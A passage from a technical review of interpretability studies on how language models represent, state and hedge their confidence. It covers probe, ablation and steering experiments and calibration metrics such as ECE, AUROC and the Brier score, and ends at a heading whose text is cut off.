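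The newline played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and multiple-choice questions, and when the model reported a number. Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, was a partial exception. Patching and swaps at the newline changed its confidence, but mean ablation there had no effect. The written reasoning also held information about confidence, so the model probably didn't need the newline.

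### What the separate judgement measures

A separate judgement could catch mistakes that the answer's probability misses. To test this, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token log-probabilities did not predict which it would reject (AUROC 0.481), but its stated confidence did (0.737). When the model then answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Activity at the newline weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (0.614), while stated confidence barely did (0.524).

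When the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the newline token alone recovered about 74% of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but ablating that token alone had no effect. The last token of the answer seems to hold much of the same information, because at the middle layers, ablating both tokens did more damage than ablating the last answer token alone. An ablation can therefore remove a real confidence signal without changing the model's confidence.

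The separate judgement may not be mainly about correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

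In the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's calibrated probability could predict. The remainder predicted whether the model would show or withhold the answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49). The earlier study had interpreted the extra information at the newline as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. These results suggest that some of it reflects the model's tendency to show its answer rather than withhold it. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the components that write the confidence score respond to the answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is right.

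If that is correct, removing the part of stated confidence that is separate from answer probability might change how readily a model commits to an answer without making its confidence much less useful for identifying errors. But this would depend on the task. In the trivia experiments, stated confidence did help predict which mistakes the model would catch.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

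A model could also represent its chance of being right and the confidence it states as different directions in the same activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models for only an answer, for only their confidence that they could answer, and for both together. They trained one probe on activations from the answer-only prompt to predict how often the model got a question right in 50 attempts, and another on activations from the confidence-only prompt to predict the confidence it stated.

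In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence on new questions. But the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has good information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

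They then steered the stated confidence. To find a direction, they asked the same questions with 11 different framings, which ranged from telling the model to assume it was probably wrong to giving it no instruction about confidence. They subtracted the activity on low-confidence replies from the activity on high-confidence replies to the same question. Adding a multiple α of this direction while the model generated its score had these effects on average stated confidence, in percent:

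| Model | Questions | α = −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Maths | 23.1 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 34.5 | 42.8 | 56.2 | 67.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 18.2 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia | 17.8 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 29.3 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia | 45.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 67.8 |

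A direction found using maths problems also changed confidence on other subjects. Llama's average confidence on trivia was 6.0% at one extreme of steering and 76.5% at the other. Directions from these base models also shifted the confidence of versions trained further as assistants. The assistant version of Llama started at 87.8%, which left little room for an increase. Steering raised its confidence to 95.8% in one direction and lowered it to 11.4% in the other.

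Miao and Ungar built the direction from comparisons that each used a single question, so it leaves out most of what distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. It may partly represent compliance with an instruction to be cautious. That makes it useful for controlling the confidence a model states, but it may not be the direction that changes when the model is unsure of an answer.

Steering can improve calibration if another signal supplies the right level of confidence. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to predict the chance of success on each maths question, then steered the stated score towards that prediction. ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The probe supplied the information about which questions were hard, and steering only transferred it to the stated score.

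The relationship between accuracy and confidence also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined the confidence direction as the difference in average activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and defined the accuracy direction in the same way. The cosine between the two directions was as high as 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt.

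Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But their joint prompt asked the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and they recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't explain the reversal, though asking for a solution may change the activity.

### Why orthogonal directions may not be independent

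A cosine near zero shows that the two probes are not aligned, but it is weak evidence that the two processes are separate. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

Probes with orthogonal directions can still give correlated results. If x is the model's activity, a probe with weights u computes u·x and a probe with weights v computes v·x. Over many questions, their covariance is

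cov(u·x, v·x) = uᵀ Σ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity. Orthogonality means only that uᵀv = 0. Suppose u reads the first number in x and v reads the second. Their directions are orthogonal, but if the two numbers always rise and fall together, so do the probes' outputs. This may also be why Miao and Ungar got a cosine near zero from probe weights but 0.26 from differences in average activity. Probe weights adjust for correlations within the activity, while differences in averages don't.

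Miao and Ungar found ten directions in recorded model activity that predicted accuracy, deleted them, and tried to predict stated confidence from the rest. The new probe kept 96% to 99% of the original R². When they deleted the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its R². The activity therefore contains largely distinct information about accuracy and stated confidence. But they deleted the directions from recordings, not from a running model, so the test doesn't show how the deletion would affect the model's answers or stated confidence.

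In a running model, an earlier component might write to both directions, so ablating it would remove both signals. Removing one direction can also change the size of the others in later layers, because transformers rescale the residual stream before using it. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation sets the 3 to zero before this rescaling, the result is (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1 even though the ablation did not target it.

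Orthogonal directions can also influence the same behaviour. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran took one direction for stated confidence and one for answer probability, and removed from each the part that pointed along the other. Steering with either remainder still changed how often the model withheld its answer.

Miao and Ungar's own steering results count against full independence between confidence and answers. When they steered confidence under the joint prompt, larger changes in stated confidence came with larger losses of accuracy. Their calibration method avoids this by having the model solve the problem and rate its confidence in separate runs. Steering can then correct the stated score without changing the answers, but partly because the steered run doesn't produce any.

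### Do the findings conflict?

The studies measured confidence in different ways and at different points:

| Measure of confidence | Had the model answered yet? | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for P(IK) | No | Restore activity at one location, or remove parts of layers | Accuracy and the probe's output often changed together |
| Reported class of confidence | Yes, and the answer was fixed | Change activity at or near the newline after the answer | The score changed |
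| Stated percentage | No, the model only rated its chances | Add a direction while the model generated the score | The score changed |

Most of these findings are compatible, because a model could retrieve a fact, write an answer, evaluate it and then report its confidence. Damage to retrieval would affect every later step, while damage to the evaluation would affect only the reported confidence. The experiments with Gemma support this order. With the ten-class prompt, blocking every later token from attending to the answer changed the reported class on 70% of questions, so the evaluation depends heavily on the answer even if it is a separate step.

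Teplica and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their experiments support. They suggest that a model's representation of confidence may come mainly from the process of answering, with little separate reasoning about uncertainty. That may be true of the P(IK) probe, which predicts whether the model can usually answer a question, but they did not test stated confidence. In their error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.007 between a probe for P(IK) and a probe for whether Gemma would accept its answer. Activity at the newline still helped to predict whether the model would change its answer, and whether the new answer would be right, after they accounted for P(IK), so P(IK) does not fully capture whether a model will stand by a particular answer.

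The task also limits what a model can base its confidence on. Miao and Ungar ask how likely a model is to solve a problem it has not attempted. With no answer to evaluate, the model's confidence has to rest on the question, for example on how difficult the problem looks. An ablation could disrupt this forecast without affecting the model's ability to judge an answer afterwards, or the reverse.

None of these studies ablated one component and measured both the P(IK) probe and stated confidence. That experiment could show whether stated confidence falls when an ablation damages fact retrieval. If stated confidence stayed high while accuracy fell, the model would become more overconfident even though the probe still tracked its accuracy.

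### How the site of an ablation affects confidence

Experiments on Gemma 3 27B show that steering at different tokens can change different kinds of confidence. Steering at the last token before the answer did not change the confidence the model later stated. But in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering at the equivalent token changed how often the model abstained on multiple-choice questions where abstaining was one of the answer options.

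Together, the experiments suggest what an ablation is likely to affect at each site:

- Where the model retrieves the fact, an ablation should affect its answer and most later measures of confidence.
- Just before the answer, it should affect the answer's probability and the choice between answering and abstaining. It should affect stated confidence mainly if the answer changes.
- Just after the answer, it can affect stated confidence and error detection without changing the answer already given, unless other tokens hold the same information.
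- Where the model writes its confidence score, it may change the score without changing the earlier evaluation.

Zeroing an uncertainty feature at every token intervenes at all these sites at once. If both accuracy and stated confidence change, researchers can repeat the ablation on only the tokens after the answer, which keeps the answer fixed.

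## Does suppressing uncertainty features make the model stop hedging?

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi found that suppressing 20 uncertainty features made one small language model stop hedging. The model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-4B, answered logic puzzles without written reasoning. With the features suppressed, it gave a flat assertion in every case where it had correctly used a word such as "might" before. The test did not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions of fact.

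### Stories that settle a question or leave it open

The puzzles are 450 short stories based on those in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025). In a typical story, someone hides a stamp in a yellow, white or black case, and the model has to say whether it is in the yellow one. In the settled version, the clues rule out the other two cases, so the stamp must be in the yellow one. In the open version, they rule out only the black case, so the stamp might be in the yellow one. There are 150 settled stories and 300 open ones.

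Mazzaccara and colleagues gave the model three ways to express uncertainty:

| Setting | The model's task | Wrongly certain replies to open stories |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | Complete a sentence that begins "The stamp" | 33 of 239 (14%) |
| Abstention | Answer, or write "I don't know" if the clues don't settle it | 82 of 300 (27%) |
| Reported score | Rate its confidence from 1 to 5 | 241 of 300 (80%) |

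When checking for hedging words, the researchers left out 61 replies that listed the possible cases or repeated the clues. For reported scores, they counted anything below 5 as uncertain, and the model still failed to report uncertainty 80% of the time. On the settled stories, it was consistently certain in all three settings.

### How the researchers chose the features

The researchers searched layers 20 to 29 of the model's 36 for transcoder features, using stories the model had answered correctly. They ranked the features in two ways.

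The first ranking measured selectivity, or how differently a feature responds to the two kinds of story:

d = (average strength on settled stories − average strength on open stories) / typical spread

They labelled a feature uncertainty-specific if d was below −0.2, certainty-specific if it was above 0.2, and shared if it was in between.

The second ranking measured how much each of the 500 most selective features raised the scores of "is" and "did" relative to "might" and "could", including indirect effects through later features. The researchers then averaged the two rankings and dropped any feature that was more active on one kind of story but made the wording of the other more likely.

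Neither measure is enough by itself. A feature that counts the clues could respond very differently to the two kinds of story without affecting the next word. Another feature could make "might" a more likely next word regardless of the story.

The researchers chose features because they push the model towards "might" and "could", so suppressing them was likely to reduce those words. They also tested the suppression on the same correct answers they had used to find the features. It is more surprising that suppressing only a few features was enough.

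### What suppression and boosting did

The researchers lowered the 20 top-ranked uncertainty features in steps, on the 206 open stories where the model had hedged correctly:

| Strength of the features | Replies that still hedged correctly |
|---|---|
| 75% | 69% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% |

Zeroing the uncertainty features lowered the total probability of the hedging words from 0.94 to 0.02 and raised that of "is" and "did" to 0.71. This suggests that the ablation changed which words the model preferred and did not simply garble its output. When 20 random features were suppressed instead, 99% of the replies still hedged. Zeroing the top 20 certainty features on the settled stories left all the replies certain and the probability of the assertive words unchanged at 0.80.

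Suppression was tested only on hedging words, so whether it would also stop the model from writing "I don't know" is unknown. The evidence for the other two settings, abstention and scoring, comes from boosting, which multiplies the features' strength. On 34 overconfident errors in the wording (33 according to the paper's appendix), multiplying by 1.5 corrected 23 replies and multiplying by 2.5 corrected 32. Tripling the strength of the same features changed 30 of the 82 wrong guesses in the abstention setting to "I don't know", but it lowered only one of the 241 wrong scores below 5.

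The boosting results show that the features can produce hedging, but not that they make the model better at judging when to hedge. The researchers boosted the features only on replies they knew were overconfident, so extra hedging could raise accuracy but never lower it. Boosting them on settled stories too would show whether the model starts to write "might" where it should write "is".

### Is certainty the default?

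Mazzaccara and colleagues explain the results by treating certainty as the model's default. On their account, a broad set of features that are active on both kinds of story pushes the model towards "is", and a small group of uncertainty features overrides this when the clues leave the question open. If these uncertainty features are too weak, the model defaults to "is" and sounds overconfident.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that uncertainty features act as an override. The certainty-specific features contributed almost nothing to the score of the assertive words, while just 15 uncertainty-specific features supplied half of the direct push towards the hedging words. The override also looked weak when the model made mistakes. Uncertainty-specific features made up 30.2% of the total activity on correctly answered open stories but only 16.9% on overconfident errors, where fewer than half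 of them were active.

The failed attempt to disrupt certainty is weaker evidence. The researchers found that the certainty-specific features hardly influenced the choice of "is", so suppressing 20 of them was unlikely to change it. A better test would suppress increasing numbers of the shared features that push towards "is". If certainty depends on many features, it should weaken gradually as more are suppressed, and suppressing any small group should not eliminate it.

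Certainty-specific features also made up 18.5% of the activity in the errors, compared with 5.3% on correctly answered open stories. A weak override alone would not obviously produce such a large rise. The model may sometimes have misclassified an open story as settled, in which case its reasoning failed before it chose a word.

The default could also come from the prompt, since "is" is a natural continuation of "The stamp". But Li and colleagues found a similar bias when they had eight Llama and Qwen models choose between words such as "must" and "might". In all four model families, accuracy was higher when the clues settled the question. Qwen2-7B was right 51.2% of the time but got both versions of a story right in only 2.4% of pairs, so it must have given the same kind of answer to both versions in nearly every pair.

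Certainty is probably not the default for every kind of question. Other researchers have found that a model declines to answer questions about named people unless it recognises the name.

### Why the reported score hardly moved

Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute the unchanged scores to saturation. On the errors, the model gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95, which left little room for a boost to change the choice.

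However, the wording errors were almost as lopsided at the start, with an average probability of 0.11 on uncertain words, and boosting corrected nearly all of them. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), make the comparison easier because they don't compress changes near 0 and 1. Boosting raised the probability of uncertain words from 0.11 to 0.95, or from −2.1 to 2.9 in log-odds. The scores below 5 started at a combined probability of 0.05, or −2.9, so an equal shift would have raised them to 2.1, a probability of 0.89. These figures are averages, and some individual scores were surely closer to certainty, but saturation would have to be much more extreme than the average suggests to explain why only one score in 241 changed.

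The features may have little influence on digits, since the researchers chose them for their effect on "might" and "could". Tripling also can't activate an inactive feature, because three times zero is zero. If most of the 20 features are inactive when the model is about to write a score, tripling them will do almost nothing. The researchers could avoid this problem by setting each feature to the value it has in hedged replies.

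Steering can change high confidence scores in other models. Miao and Ungar built a direction from reported scores and used it to lower the average confidence of the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B from 88.4% to 38.6%. Kumaran and colleagues steered the scores of answers that contained no hedging words, so a model's score can change even when the wording of its answer does not.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. These models write out their reasoning and often backtrack after proposing an answer, with words such as "Wait" or "But". The researchers built one direction from the models' reported confidence and another from the difference between final answers and those the models went on to reconsider. The confidence direction changed both reported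 confidence and the probability of backtracking. The backtracking direction changed the probability of backtracking about as strongly but barely affected reported confidence.

A ceiling effect can't explain that result, because the backtracking direction had little effect even when the researchers tried to lower the scores. On a scale from 0 to 9, it lowered them by at most 0.6 points, while the confidence direction lowered them by 3.3 to 5.2. Backtracking words are not quite hedges, and the models are much larger than Qwen3-4B, but the comparison makes it more likely that features chosen for their effect on words are only weakly connected to numerical scores.

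The prompt for the score is also ambiguous. The model has to report its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without first giving an answer. A model that was sure the clues didn't settle the question might reasonably report a 5, so some of the 241 scores may not be mistakes.

### Did the ablation change tone or judgement?

In these stories, writing "is" instead of "might" makes the answer wrong as well as confident. The ablated model would write the same sentence whether it still represents the possibility that the stamp is in the white case but can no longer write "might", or no longer represents that possibility at all.

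Researchers could check whether the ablation changed the model's judgement as well as its wording by asking the ablated model to list every case where the stamp could be. If it named only the yellow case, its judgement would have changed. If it still named both, the change would mainly be in its wording.

The evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty features only help the model choose hedging words. Many of the most influential features have labels such as "possibility" and "variations of could", which suggests that they help to select words. But boosting features found with "might" and "could" also led the model to write "I don't know". Boosting them also worked in other languages, though less well, raising accuracy on open stories from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian and from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese. The features therefore represent more than a few English words.

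The features may represent possibility in general rather than the model's doubt about its own answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested them on questions about probable and improbable events from *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), a study of how language models represent plausibility. They set the features to their strength in the stories, or up to five times that strength, and had another model rate how certain the replies sounded. The replies became less certain, and for improbable events the shift grew with the boost. When asked whether someone could eat soup using a bucket, the model first agreed that it was technically possible, but after the intervention it called the question playful. The model treated the event differently, which doesn't necessarily mean it had become less sure of a fact.

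### Hedging on questions of fact

Tone is easier to separate from content in factual questions, because "I think it's Port Vila" and "It's Port Vila" give the same answer. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of uncertainty on such questions. Verbal uncertainty is how doubtful a reply sounds, which a larger model scored from 0 to 1. Semantic uncertainty is how unsure the model is about which answer to give, however it phrases that answer.

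To estimate semantic uncertainty, they sampled ten replies to each question, grouped the ones with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of replies in group c. If seven replies name Port Vila and three name Luganville, the semantic entropy is 0.61. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

A model's wording is only a moderate guide to how much its answers vary. The correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty, averaged over three sets of questions, was about 0.3 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B.

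Part of the mismatch comes from how semantic entropy is measured. If a model replies "I don't know" ten times, it sounds very uncertain, but its semantic entropy is zero because the replies all mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B consistently refused to answer 31% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about named people and things, and the correlation between how uncertain it sounded and its semantic entropy was only 0.05. On general trivia, where it consistently refused 1.4% of questions, the correlation was 0.59.

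Ji and colleagues then looked for a direction that controls verbal uncertainty. They computed it at the last token of the question, by subtracting the model's average activity on questions it answered confidently from its average on questions it answered with great uncertainty. Adding this direction to the model's activity made its replies sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found on trivia had the same effect on the other question sets.

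The single linear feature said to govern verbal uncertainty may represent refusal as much as hedging. In the experiment on hallucinations, the uncertain examples had to score at least 0.9 for uncertainty. The scoring instructions give a refusal a score of 1, but give only 0.4 to a reply that offers an answer after "I'm not really sure". Most of the uncertain examples were therefore probably refusals. In one example, Llama correctly named the Harlem as the third river around Manhattan. Adding a small amount of the feature's direction made it hedge the same answer, and adding more made it decline to answer.

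### Adding hedges where answers vary

Ji and colleagues used the direction to add doubt to replies that sounded surer than the samples warranted. They set the amount of steering, α, to the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

They first rescaled semantic uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, and kept α between zero and a maximum for each model. In the Port Vila example, the rescaled value is 0.61 / 2.30, or 0.27. If the reply has a verbal uncertainty of 0.05, α is 0.22. Since α can't be negative, the method can add hedges but not remove them.

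| Model | Correlation of verbal and semantic uncertainty | Confident wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

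Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average in relative terms, but the models did not become more accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points. Of that drop, 6.7 points came from a fall in wrong answers of any kind, because the model refused more often, and the other 3.4 points were wrong answers that it now hedged.

Some of the improvement came from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction. On trivia, steering Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors reduced its confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as much as steering with the uncertainty direction did (19.0%). The uncertainty direction had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. There it reduced confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors reduced them to 35.2%.

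### When a model hedges in its reasoning

In models that reason in writing, expressions of doubt can affect the answer as well as the tone. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models' activations on sentences in which the models assessed their own certainty. Subtracting this direction made such sentences rarer in the models' reasoning on 50 new tasks, and adding it made them more common. The researchers measured how often the sentences appeared, but not whether the doubts were justified.

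When Cheng and colleagues steered their models slightly towards confidence from the first token, responses became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Accuracy fell further on some hard problems, with one model dropping from 80.8% to 75.8% on a competition maths test. Steering only after a model had written 5,000 tokens restored most of the lost accuracy. Early uncertainty may lead a model to recheck steps that the rest of its solution depends on.

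### Does the remaining wording track accuracy?

The story experiment suggests that ablation can remove the information in a model's hedges. Before ablation, Qwen3-4B's wording distinguished settled stories from open ones with an AUROC of about 0.93, counting the 239 open stories the researchers scored. If the ablated model asserts an answer to every story, the AUROC falls to 0.5. This assumes that removing the uncertainty features doesn't change the model's responses to settled stories or its existing errors, which seems likely.

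That AUROC measures how well the wording separates two kinds of story, not right answers from wrong ones. An open story never reveals where the stamp is, so nobody can check a claim that it is in the yellow case. If someone hid the stamp at random in one of the two remaining cases, a model that always named one with 100% confidence would be right half the time and overconfident by 50 percentage points. A model that wrote "might" would be right to express doubt, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would hedge more when four cases remained than when two did.

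Ji and colleagues came closest to an ablation on factual questions when they subtracted their direction. They scored how certain the replies sounded, but did not compare that certainty with accuracy. Their other tests compared wording mainly with semantic uncertainty, which can be low even when the model is wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that for 39% to 99% of questions with a hallucinated answer, depending on the dataset, the sampled answers all meant the same thing, so their semantic entropy was zero. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

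To test this directly, researchers could suppress the features on factual questions and compare hedging with accuracy before and after suppression. They would need to ask the model to hedge when unsure, because Ji and colleagues found that these models otherwise rarely hedged without refusing to answer. They could score the hedges with a scale like the one Terranova and colleagues built from native speakers' judgements.

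The same test should record how much the sampled answers agree, to distinguish a change in tone from a change in how the model chooses between answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* groups replies by meaning and measures agreement as the share of replies in the largest group.

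## Does ablation change the confidence score the model reports?

Ablation can change a model's reported confidence by tens of percentage points without changing its answers. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who removed components that push the score up, the opposite of uncertainty features. Calibration error fell, in one case almost to zero, but the new scores in that case were probably about as useful as giving every answer the same score.

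Earlier steering experiments had mixed results. Miao and Ungar moved stated percentages up and down roughly linearly, but Mazzaccara and colleagues barely changed a 1-to-5 score when they boosted features linked to words such as "might". Neither study measured how removing a component changes the reported score.

### Finding the components that inflate confidence

Zhao and colleagues studied the assistant versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the question sets PopQA, NQ-Open and MMLU (about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects). They intervened only in a separate prompt where the model rated its finished answers, so accuracy could not change.

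A reported percentage is hard to trace to its causes because it changes in jumps. A component might push strongly towards lower confidence and still leave "95" as the most likely number. The researchers therefore used a continuous measure, the target-set logit difference, which compares the logits of high-confidence tokens with those of low-confidence tokens. A logit is the raw score a token gets before the model converts scores to probabilities.

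For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the rating prompt and replaced that answer with the true one. A model with good judgement should become more confident after this swap. The researchers kept only the cases where it became much less confident, for example if it rated Luganville much higher than Port Vila as the capital of Vanuatu.

They then traced which connections inside the model carried the difference. Testing each connection separately would take too long, so they estimated its effect from a slope, meaning how much the confidence measure changes when the connection's activity changes slightly. A single slope can mislead. Suppose a component raises the measure one for one until its activity reaches 1, and has no further effect after that. Its activity is 2 with the model's own answer and 0 with the true one. The slope at 2 is zero, so the component seems irrelevant, although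 it accounts for a full point of the difference. The method the researchers used, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole range:

effect ≈ (activity with own answer − activity with true answer) × average slope

In the example this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

The highest-ranked components were mostly MLPs in the middle and late layers, with some attention heads, acting at the last token before the score. According to Kumaran and colleagues, the model has already evaluated its answer by then and is retrieving the result. The components also differed from those that find the answer. Zhao and colleagues traced fact retrieval in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, and the overlap they measured corresponds to three shared components out of the top ten. Cases where the true answer raised confidence depended on a different set of components, with none of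 the top ten in common.

### What removing them did to calibration

The researchers intervened on only the ten highest-ranked components. Besides mean ablation, they tried a form of steering that kept each component's output h but subtracted part of a direction v:

v = average of (h with the model's own wrong answer − h with the true answer)

new h = h − αv

The strength α ran from 0 to 1. The table gives ECE over all the questions, including those the model answered correctly.

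| Model | Questions | Original ECE | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | about 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

These components clearly influence the reported score, but the effect of mean ablation on calibration varied widely between datasets. In Llama, it removed nearly all of the calibration error on PopQA but almost none on MMLU, where it also worsened the Brier score from 0.265 to 0.269. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQ-Open, although nine of the ten ablated components were the same on both datasets.

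Zhao and colleagues suggest that mean ablation works when a few components carry most of the overconfidence and fails when it is spread across many. Replacing a component's output with its average may also keep the reported score near the top of the scale if that average comes from prompts on which the model is usually very confident.

Steering was more predictable. In most cases ECE fell until α reached about 0.5 or 0.6 and then rose again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering may disrupt useful confidence signals or magnify errors in the estimated direction. Some of the rise could also come from steering lowering confidence too far. At α = 0.8, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.201 and a Brier score of 0.204 on NQ-Open. A model that gets 20% of its answers right and rates all of them at 0% would score 0.20 on both measures, so the steering had probably lowered nearly every confidence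 score to about 0%.

### Correcting the scores without changing the model

A simple correction of the outputs did better than either intervention. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each reported score s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(As + B)))

Zhao and colleagues fitted A and B on half of the questions and tested the curve on the other half. Llama's ECE on PopQA fell to 0.008. In the other three cases, Platt scaling brought ECE to between 0.016 and 0.036, lower each time than mean ablation or the best steering. Platt scaling needs labelled answers, but so does choosing the best α. The researchers present the fall in ECE from their interventions as evidence that they had found components that cause overconfidence, and weren't trying to beat corrections like Platt scaling.

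Temperature scaling did much worse on PopQA, with an ECE of 0.302, because it divides the log-odds of a score by T, which can lower a score of 90% towards 50% but never below. If nearly all of Llama's scores began above 50%, the smallest ECE temperature scaling could leave is 50% minus the model's accuracy. An ECE of 0.302 suggests that Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly.

### Did the scores become more informative?

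A constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy, a, has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of a(1 − a), so it is a useful benchmark for the ablated scores. The paper by Zhao and colleagues does not include the comparisons below.

After mean ablation, Llama had a Brier score of 0.161 on PopQA. One of the paper's plots gives an accuracy of 20.3%, which appears to belong to this case and fits the temperature-scaling result. A constant forecast of 20.3% would score

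0.203 × 0.797 = 0.162

To within rounding, the ablated model's Brier score of 0.161 was no better than that of a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. Its low ECE of 0.018 is therefore what an uninformative constant would get. This conclusion depends on the accuracy: if Llama had answered 25% of the questions correctly, the constant would have scored 0.188, and the ablated model's 0.161 would have been a real improvement.

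The scores could have included some useful variation, offset by a few very bad scores, but the overall calibration error is too small for much of this to have happened.

Steering Llama at α = 0.5 gave a worse ECE, 0.063, and a better Brier score, 0.146. The decomposition of the Brier score makes it possible to estimate how much information these scores must contain. The reliability term is at least the square of ECE, so

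resolution ≥ a(1 − a) + ECE² − Brier

This gives at least 0.020 for steering, compared with 0.001 for mean ablation. The intervention with the lowest ECE produced the less useful scores.

The same comparison is possible for three other cases. The NQ-Open accuracies are estimates from the temperature-scaling results, and the MMLU accuracy comes from the paper.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Brier score of a constant | Mean ablation | Steering |
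|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | about 20% | 0.16 | 0.161 | 0.146 (α = 0.5) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-Open | about 20% | 0.16 | 0.304 | 0.159 (α = 0.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | about 25% | 0.19 | 0.273 | 0.199 (α = 0.6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 62.5% | 0.234 | 0.298 | 0.263 (α = 0.6) |

Only Llama's steered scores on PopQA were clearly better than giving every answer the same confidence. On MMLU, Llama scored 0.269 after mean ablation, which is worse than the 0.25 from rating every answer at 50%.

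A confidence score that does worse than a constant can still contain information, because relabelling its values might correct their overall level. AUROC would have helped to show whether this score does, but Zhao and colleagues evaluated their interventions only with ECE and the Brier score. Their results establish that the components raise reported confidence, but not that removing them helps the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

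### The components respond to changed answers, whether or not they are true

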